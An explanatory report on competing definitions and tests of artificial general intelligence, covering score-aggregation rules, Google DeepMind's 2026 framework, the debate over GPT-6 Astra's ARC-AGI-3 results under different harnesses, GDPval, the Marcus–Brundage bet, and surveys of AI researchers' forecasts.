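A score on a test designed for people may not mean the same thing for a machine. People's abilities are correlated, so someone who does well on an IQ test tends to do well at school and at work. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that AI abilities are not correlated in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found AI systems' scores rising together with the computing power used in training. This partly answers the objection because it shows that larger models tend to improve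 across the board, but it does not show that a model good at remembering short lists will also remember a customer's instructions.

Hendrycks and colleagues also disagree with many users about whether workarounds should count as abilities. A model can compensate for having no long-term memory by processing a huge amount of text at once, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. The researchers call such workarounds "capability contortions" and do not want judges to mistake them for the missing abilities. Processing that much text takes a lot of computation and, they argue, fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. An employer who cares only whether the work gets done may not mind the workaround.

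### One profile, three verdicts

A model's total score also depends on how the domain scores are combined. Suppose Model A scores 100%, the human level, in eight of the ten domains and 2% in the other two, visual processing and long-term memory storage, while Model B scores 75% in every domain.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the domains | 80.4%: not AGI, but about four-fifths of the way | 75%: not AGI, and slightly behind A |
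| Human level in most domains | 8 of 10: AGI | 0 of 10: not AGI |
| No gaps, so the weakest domain decides | 2%: nowhere near AGI | 75%: not AGI, but far ahead of A |

In this example, Model A counts as an AGI, most of the way there, or barely started, depending on the definition, even though the test results are the same. The ranking of the two models also changes. Raising Model A's scores in its weak domains from 2% to 30% adds less than six points to its average but makes its lowest score 15 times as high.

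Hendrycks and colleagues use the average but warn against relying on it. They write that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that can't retain anything between sessions can be generally intelligent. He objects to equal weights because a 90% score on processing speed adds nine points to the total whether or not the system has a memory.

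*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) turns the no-gaps rule into a formal scale. A system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests for that family.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a rule between these extremes, using a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. At p = 1 the result is the ordinary average, so strengths fully make up for weaknesses. The geometric mean (p = 0) and the harmonic mean (p = −1) both penalise uneven profiles, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the weakest score. Model A gets 80% at p = 1, 46% at p = 0 and 9% at p = −1. Fourati's measure is the average of the results for p from −1 to 1.

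Fourati's measure lowers GPT-5's score from a starting total of 58% to 24%. He finds the lower figure closer to the model's results on hard reasoning tests, but a percentage on one benchmark isn't directly comparable to a combined score for ten domains.

The result also depends on the number used to replace scores of zero. A geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with one in a thousand would give about 31%, and no observation could show which replacement is right.

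Fourati defends the strict no-gaps rule by noting that people with a severe weakness in one ability usually have general impairment. But under that rule, a deaf adult, who would score close to zero on auditory processing, would count as lacking general intelligence, and nobody would accept that conclusion. A sensible version would have to specify which gaps matter, which means choosing weights again.

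### Is AGI relative to a choice of tasks?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar argues that calling a system an AGI requires specifying a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power and tools. Majumdar proves, among other results, that no notion of generality is independent of the mix of tasks. Claiming that a system is an AGI without specifying these things is therefore undefined rather than false.

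He also proves that very small changes in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI. Whether this matters in practice depends on what counts as a small change. Suppose a system must succeed on 95% of tasks to count as AGI, and it succeeds on 99%. If examiners replace one task in every hundred, its success rate can fall by at most one percentage point, so it still passes. But if they lightly reword every task, it might fail them all. Only testing can show whether real systems have this weakness.

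Majumdar's last result is that no computer program can reliably certify AGI. It rests on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can inspect every other program and always decide correctly whether it has some particular behaviour. The theorem also applies to whether a program ever crashes, but engineers still test programs and sometimes prove that a specific one is safe. Examiners can similarly test an AI system on tasks drawn at random from an agreed mix. If it succeeds on 970 of 1,000, they can be about 95% confident that its true success rate on that mix is between 96% and 98%. This works only after they agree on the mix, so it doesn't refute Majumdar's main point.

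The four proposals hold up fairly well against this argument because their designers make the necessary choices. Legg and Hutter weight all computable environments by simplicity, and Hendrycks and colleagues give ten domains equal weight. The objection applies most to unqualified phrases such as "human-level AI".

### Should fast adaptation replace AGI?

Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues would drop the word "general". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that people are good at the tasks evolution prepared them for and at learning related ones, and seem general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, plays far worse than a modest computer program.

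They then require a definition to be achievable in principle, consistent with the word "general", and possible to assess. They argue that Legg and Hutter's definition is not achievable because no finite system can do well in every computable environment, and that the Hendrycks definition is inconsistent with the word "general" because it calls human abilities general. They instead propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. They would measure it by how quickly the AI learns a new task.

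Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper answers that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Majumdar's insistence on a stated budget helps here, because both sides can be right if the brain may be general with unlimited resources but isn't with a lifetime's.

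The objection to Legg and Hutter is weaker than it looks, because Υ is a scale and a system can score high on it without excelling everywhere. The criticism that human abilities are not truly general is fair, but it is partly a dispute about the word "general". Calling the Hendrycks score a measure of "human-like breadth" would answer it without changing the tests.

Under the proposed replacement, somebody must still decide which tasks are important and which people a system has to exceed. Speed of learning also depends on what the system already knows. A model that has practised on thousands of similar games will pick up the next one quickly, which is why Chollet corrects for priors and experience. Adaptation is a serious candidate for measurement, but measuring it requires most of the same choices as defining AGI.

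### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Some critics argue that even a perfectly defined AGI would not be a milestone. They see AI as a "normal technology", which will have large effects but spread gradually, as electricity and computers did. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which everybody could see had worked and which changed the war almost at once. AI's abilities improve continuously, so no particular threshold stands out, and businesses would still need products, training and new ways of organising work before the economy changed, which might take decades. By this argument, people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, from its effects.

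Todd accepts that the cut-off for "general enough" is arbitrary, but he defends the human level as a natural place to draw it. He argues that AI remains a tool until it can do almost everything people do, at which point it could act on its own and would be more like additional workers than a new machine. He adds that AI able to automate AI research could greatly speed up progress.

The possibility of AI automating AI research is the best answer to the argument from slow diffusion, because an AI company could use such a system in its own laboratory without waiting for hospitals and banks to reorganise. But this is a narrower milestone, since a system could automate AI research and remain poor at most other jobs. Automation could also arrive gradually, with AI doing 40% of the research work one year and 70% the next, in which case no single day would mark the change.

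Declaring AGI can have practical consequences, so the critics go too far when they conclude that it would have none. The AGI clause in OpenAI and Microsoft's contract attached consequences to a declaration until the companies removed it. Those consequences came from the contract, not from any jump in what the AI could do. A threshold can matter because people agreed that it would, and then they need to word it carefully.

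### What a proof can decide

Researchers can use mathematics to show that a definition contradicts itself, that no computer can evaluate it, or that two sound definitions disagree. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce new examples that judges cannot tell from the originals. For instance, a system is intelligent with respect to "images in the style of Studio Ghibli" when judges cannot tell its pictures from the studio's own. Ng shows that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, is a special case of this definition. Legg and Hutter's measure also fits within it as one facet.

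Ng's definition doesn't require learning. He would still count a language model with frozen parameters and completely predictable output as intelligent in a field if it answers that field's questions correctly, even though it can no longer learn anything. Chollet's measure would give the model no credit for new skills, because it cannot acquire any. Neither researcher is wrong, and Ng treats the speed of learning as a separate quality that can be measured alongside intelligence.

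The choice of definition depends on its purpose. An employer with a steady flow of similar work may care only whether the answers are right. Someone who must use the same system in unfamiliar situations needs to know how well it learns. Researchers cannot settle by mathematical proof which of these needs the term "AGI" should serve.

### Google DeepMind's 2026 framework

Developers could settle that question by agreeing to use one measure. Google DeepMind has proposed the most detailed one from a laboratory. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues divided cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

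Burnell and colleagues' list of faculties only partly matches the list from Hendrycks and colleagues, which has separate domains for mathematics and speed. Burnell and colleagues measure speed alongside the faculties, not as one of them, because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

They propose three steps:

1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
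2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Work out what share of the people the system beats on each faculty, and publish the ten results as a profile, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

This meets more of the requirements for a rigorous definition than any company wording, because it specifies what a system is compared with and an outsider checks the evidence. Burnell and colleagues do not publish a single score, but they treat a result below the human median on any faculty as a significant weakness. They write that lagging behind people on even one faculty shows that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Model A scored near zero in two domains, so it would not meet this standard.

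Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and because users get the whole system. They acknowledge that if the system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the examiner learns how well it searches and nothing about its memory. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

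The framework lacks tests and results, and its published profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Many good tests of the other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those first four faculties and executive functions. They say nobody has yet established how a weakness in one faculty affects real work.

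Outside researchers have begun to use Google DeepMind's list of abilities. *Gubernaut* (2026), which describes software that regulates the emotional behaviour of AI agents, uses the list to specify which abilities the software changes. The agents' social cognition improved in tests, but the tests did not include the comparison with humans that DeepMind's framework requires.

No other developer has yet publicly committed to judging its own models by the framework. The same is true of the Hendrycks score, although its many authors include a researcher at LG AI Research. None of the authors lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta or xAI as an affiliation.

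## Tests of real models against definitions of AGI

When two executives said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, there was no agreed test for checking the claim, but there were many separate ones. OpenAI and outside groups had already run several of these on the model in question.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI president Greg Brockman predicted that people looking back in a few years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, which cites The Verge. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

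OpenAI was more cautious than its president, Brockman. Its launch posts listed benchmark results but did not mention AGI, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). When someone asked whether OpenAI had now officially declared AGI, Brockman avoided the question by saying that AGI was not a sharply defined threshold that anyone could measure mathematically, according to *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, a report in the Swiss newspaper Blick. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

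Before the launch, Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everybody would recognise as AGI, but people have their own definitions and it has turned out to be "almost this blurry thing". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next model would cross most people's threshold.

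The interviewer suggested that AGI requires a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that how a system stores memories is a detail. He cares whether it learns from its user and adapts to that person's needs. He was impressed by how far models get by writing notes to themselves. A year earlier, Altman had said GPT-5 fell short because it could not keep learning on its own. That objection is much weaker if notes are good enough.

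Brockman's remark about learning comes close to a definition, but it has no point of comparison and no threshold. Earlier in 2026, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said he was "70 to 80% there", but he gave no scale for that figure.

On September 6 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, so The Next Web treats the post partly as a sales pitch. Huang's claim could be true, but he offered no evidence that would help anyone judge it.

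In March, Huang said AGI had been achieved, defining it as an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. On an earnings call in late summer, he called the AGI milestone senseless, TechSpot reports.

Sources disagree about whether Brockman used a definition. The Next Web writes that he relied on OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which it attributes to the charter, although it comes from OpenAI's About page. The AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman's quoted words fit the society's reading better, because he told reporters he left it "up to the reader" to decide, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

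### The AGI Society's comparison

On September 10, a week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests for general intelligence that researchers have proposed since the Turing test of 1950.

Many of the older proposals describe a feat and leave the details to the examiner. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something its designers cannot explain from the system's design. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The Robot Student Test requires a robot to earn a university degree, and Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs people do for a living. The society's list also includes newer benchmarks for AI assistants, measures of how long a task an AI can finish alone, and work on robots, video games, automated science and driverless cars.

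Astra's results cover only part of that list:

| Test | What the system has to do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve extremely hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out technical jobs by typing commands | 57.9% |
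| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automate a workflow with many steps | 41.4% |
| Imitation game | Converse like a person | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |

The society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed. For example, Astra has not taken the coffee test, since it works in software and has no body.

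The percentages are hard to compare. No individual could get 57% of Humanity's Last Exam right, because its questions cover so many specialist fields, but an experienced clerk might score higher than 59% on office tasks. Without human results for the same tests under the same conditions, a reader cannot tell from the scores whether a model matches human performance.

Most of the numbers also came from OpenAI, which changed five of its published figures after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, did its own testing.

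The society also considers which system a claim is about. Within days of the launch, OpenAI released a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The society counts this as evidence about what OpenAI is developing, but does not credit Astra with abilities that the other model demonstrated. If a company could combine the best results of all its models, it could meet a broad definition long before any single model did.

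### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of two-dimensional puzzle games with no instructions. An AI agent receives a text version of the screen, chooses an action, receives the result, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so an agent that solves a game by trying everything scores poorly.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to get the human baseline, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. When the test came out in early 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%. At the time, François Chollet said that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

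The difference is mostly in what the model can remember. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next and loses the rest of its private reasoning.

OpenAI had complained about this harness in late July, five weeks before it released Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's engineers built a version that kept the reasoning and replaced old history with a summary, a technique they call compaction. On the public games, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

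ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways, using a "provider adapter" that keeps the reasoning and allows compaction. Developers can set how much a model reasons before it acts, and the gap between the harnesses depends heavily on that setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
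| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. At the low setting the harness alone is worth about 80 points.

With reasoning switched off (top row), the adapter still raised Astra's score by more than 60 points. This is hard to square with the usual explanation that Astra did better because it could remember its reasoning, since there should have been little or nothing to remember. Compaction, which preserves a summary of the game so far, is probably responsible for much of the gain. Oddly, a little reasoning did worse than none in the standard harness, possibly because the model made its plans in its reasoning, which the harness throws away, and so wrote poorer notes.

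ARC Prize defends the score from the standard harness because the harness treats every company's model alike, and because the foundation expects a future AGI to manage under those conditions. The score with the adapter shows what the model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The adapter is also closer to the conditions for the human testers, who had their ordinary memories. However, it suits OpenAI's models in particular, so the 99.9% score is a poor basis for ranking Astra against a competitor.

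Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some independent researchers say Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's description of the adapter does not support that claim for this test, because the adapter changes what the model retains without revealing the rules of a game. IEEE Spectrum warns that intelligence tests produce false negatives as well as false positives, because a test taker can look stupid just from not knowing the procedure. The standard score may be partly a false negative.

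A harness can also give a model too much help for a fair comparison with people. In another setup, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrol movements. The people in ARC Prize's study had no such tools, so the foundation treats those results as the joint performance of a model and its software.

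ARC Prize says people can solve every game, while OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score only 48%. Both can be right, because a game counts as solvable if some people finish it, and many testers were slow or gave up. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, so it beat the typical successful player, which is a higher standard than beating the typical person.

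The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but it now says Astra has passed human parity on its measure. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has met the efficiency requirement for one set of games with fixed rules and goals. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not enough evidence to call Astra an AGI.

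### Measuring economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to do economically valuable work. The company's closest attempt to measure this ability is GDPval, a benchmark it introduced in September 2025. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare an AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

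In the first GDPval results, graders judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. These figures are a year old and predate Astra by several models. According to Blick, OpenAI's material on Astra adds evidence from GDPval but no single value that would settle whether the model is an AGI.

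Even a very high score on GDPval would not show that an AI meets the charter's definition. The benchmark covers work on a computer but not manual labour. The original version gives the AI a written brief and one attempt, whereas much of a real job is finding out what the client wants and revising a draft after criticism. The score counts ties as successes, but the charter requires AI to outperform people. The charter also requires a highly autonomous system, but in GDPval somebody else has already decided what needs doing.

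Suppose an accountant works 40 hours a week and spends 15 of them on self-contained documents like those in GDPval. If an AI matches or beats the accountant on 80% of the documents, and each takes about the same time, the AI can do 12 hours of the week's work, or 30% of the job. The 80% score covers only the 15 hours spent on documents, so reading it as a share of the whole job would overstate what the AI can do.

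Tests of computer use come closer to measuring autonomy. OSWorld 2.0, for example, requires a model to pursue a goal through a long series of decisions. Astra raised the success rate on it from 65.7% to 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, against 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. But a business that gave its records to a system with these results would still have to find and fix the 27% of tasks that went wrong.

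Researchers have also tested AI by putting it in charge of messier work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes simulated vending machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It calls these the best attempts so far to measure the gap between tidy tasks and ordinary work, and considers the nature of that gap one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. These experiments are realistic but hard to repeat, because customers differ from one café to another.

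### A bet on ten tasks

One proposal has a list of tasks, a pass mark, a deadline and judges. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published it as a bet in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agree that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They describe four as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most capable people can do:

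| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn a new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
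| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

An AI that did all the ordinary and expert tasks would have completed six of the ten, so it would need two of the last four to reach the passing score of eight. Hardly anyone alive could do that many. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, similarly says that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence.

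Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since Marcus helped develop the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues but answered Huang by pointing to the bet. However, Marcus made the bet ten months before that definition appeared, so he was citing an older standard.

Brundage was confident enough to accept ten-to-one stakes. If AI completes eight tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. The bet favours Brundage only if the chance of success is above about 91%. They have since promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, so the result decides only where the money goes.

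The panel has not yet reached a verdict. It has until after the end of 2027, and its members may take months to decide. Some evidence already bears on particular tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. Astra's checking of the proposed Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, although the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

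Marcus and Brundage do not require one unaltered system to do everything. They allow some tailoring for each task, using up to about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of a person's work. AI could therefore pass even if no product on sale could do eight of the tasks. The judges also have a lot of discretion, because they must decide what counts as a Pulitzer-quality book, and real Pulitzer juries often disagree about that.

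### The arguments about Astra

Brockman's best argument is that the same system now solves hard scientific problems and does routine office work, through the interfaces people use. That combination is new, and it answers the old complaint that each AI system does only one thing. Forrester accepts that AGI has arrived but rates it "barely competent". Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, had also said by the spring that AGI was already here.

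In 2026, before Astra existed, the academic Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. They reasoned partly that nobody expects a person to be perfect or to master every field. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that Chen and colleagues have redefined the term. In their view, AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and high scores on familiar and often gameable benchmarks do not demonstrate it.

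Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result weakens this reply but does not defeat it. The games were unfamiliar, and most of the score came from learning their rules efficiently, but a real workplace is less orderly than a game. Marcus seems to have been impressed. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, gleem quotes him as saying that reports suggest Astra is "a genuine advance". Marcus was especially pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, as he has urged for years. ARC Prize saw this in the compact notation that Astra invented to track objects and plans.

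In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system has entered a different category of intelligence. She doubts that Astra is an AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But the lack of a stable definition is a reason to withhold judgment, since it would equally undermine any claim to have shown that Astra is not an AGI.

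Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, confidently predicts that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If someone found 20 of them, Astra would fail Walsh's standard, which is matching all human cognitive abilities. The same 20 failures would barely matter under Google DeepMind's 2025 wording, which requires only most cognitive tasks. Walsh and Brockman could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the AGI era had begun.

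## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

The disagreement between Walsh and Brockman shows little about how common either view is. Surveys put the same question to hundreds or thousands of specialists, so they can show how opinions are distributed. But a small change in how a question describes AGI can shift the answers by decades, and some surveys leave respondents to supply their own definition.

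### What the AAAI asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. A panel of 24 experienced researchers covered 17 topics, and the society surveyed its wider community on the same topics. The survey had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America.

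Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives this figure and the report's statement that the field has no formal definition of AGI and no agreed criteria for testing it. Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research contributed to the AGI chapter, but the panel did not speak for anyone's employer.

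The question covered every current approach, but journalists have reported the 76% as a result about language models. The Decoder's headline mentions only language models, and Fortune (2025) reported the result alongside a remark by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that scaling them up alone would not lead to human-level AI.

Without an agreed definition, two respondents could expect the same future systems and still answer differently. Suppose both think AI will soon handle most office work but will never learn a job over several years as an employee does. One considers that AGI and ticks "likely". The other thinks AGI must be able to learn on the job, so they tick "very unlikely" and are counted in the same 76% as people who expect progress to stall.

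Respondents also chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). The panel warned that self-selection may have biased the embodied AI results. The AGI figure probably has the same problem, and it comes from fewer than 475 people.

On the survey's strategy questions, 77% of respondents put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, according to a forum post by Teun van der Weij. The Decoder reports that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop, while 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. Most respondents therefore had a view on who should control AGI, although their field had not agreed on a definition of it.

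### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, avoids the word "AGI" in its main questions. This is sensible, because only about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference seemed to know what the letters stand for, according to Todd. In October 2023 the group surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published in a journal in October 2025, describes two questions about AI that outperforms people at everything.

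- High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

For both questions, the researchers told respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

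| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents, 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance, 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

The 2023 dates for a 50% chance are 69 years apart, and the gap was wider in both earlier surveys. This is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can take blood pressure, lift patients, keep records and do everything else a nurse does.

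Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but one possibility is the order of the questions. Before answering about all occupations, respondents were asked to estimate when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. The most common type of write-in answer to that last question was computer and mathematical work, with 91 responses. By early 2026, Todd rated AI as expert-level at coding tasks lasting several hours.

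Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In a preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may imagine physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have thought about adoption despite being told not to. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

The format of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents, chosen at random, gave the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within periods such as 10, 20 or 50 years. Both groups saw the same definition of machines that do every task, but the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The researchers do not know which format gives more accurate forecasts.

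Grace and colleagues arrived at 2047 by fitting a curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year when the average reached 50%. Many summaries call this the "median" date, but it is not the date that the middle respondent gave. If one researcher gives a 90% chance of an event by 2035 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, a probability that neither of them chose.

Individual forecasts varied widely around the average. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines that can do every task 11 years earlier than the others did. Of those asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about that date, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

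Respondents gave these forecasts seven months after the release of GPT-4, and the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 shows how quickly opinion can move. The dates are weak evidence of what the same people would answer today, but the gap between the two questions appeared in all three surveys and is still the clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts.

### Eight definitions and no common date

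The research organisation RAND reviewed the field in 2026. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list eight definitions that forecasters and companies use:

1. doing most economically valuable work;
2. doing most human professions as well as a typical person;
3. matching or beating the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks;
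4. matching a well-educated adult's range of cognitive abilities;
5. pursuing complex goals independently;
6. automating AI research;
7. automating scientific research in general;
8. causing economic or social change as large as the industrial revolution.

Several of these definitions come from researchers' formal published proposals. Most of the definitions on the list concern what an AI can do, but the last concerns effects on society, which depend on how quickly people adopt the technology.

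Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it; people use it widely; and it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they may be forecasting different stages. Productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, though software can spread much faster.

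Pooling forecasts of different events gives a meaningless date. These are some of the best-known ones:

| Forecast | Event | Made in | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2023 | 2116 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | A system meets the site's own criteria for AGI | Early 2026 | About 2033 |
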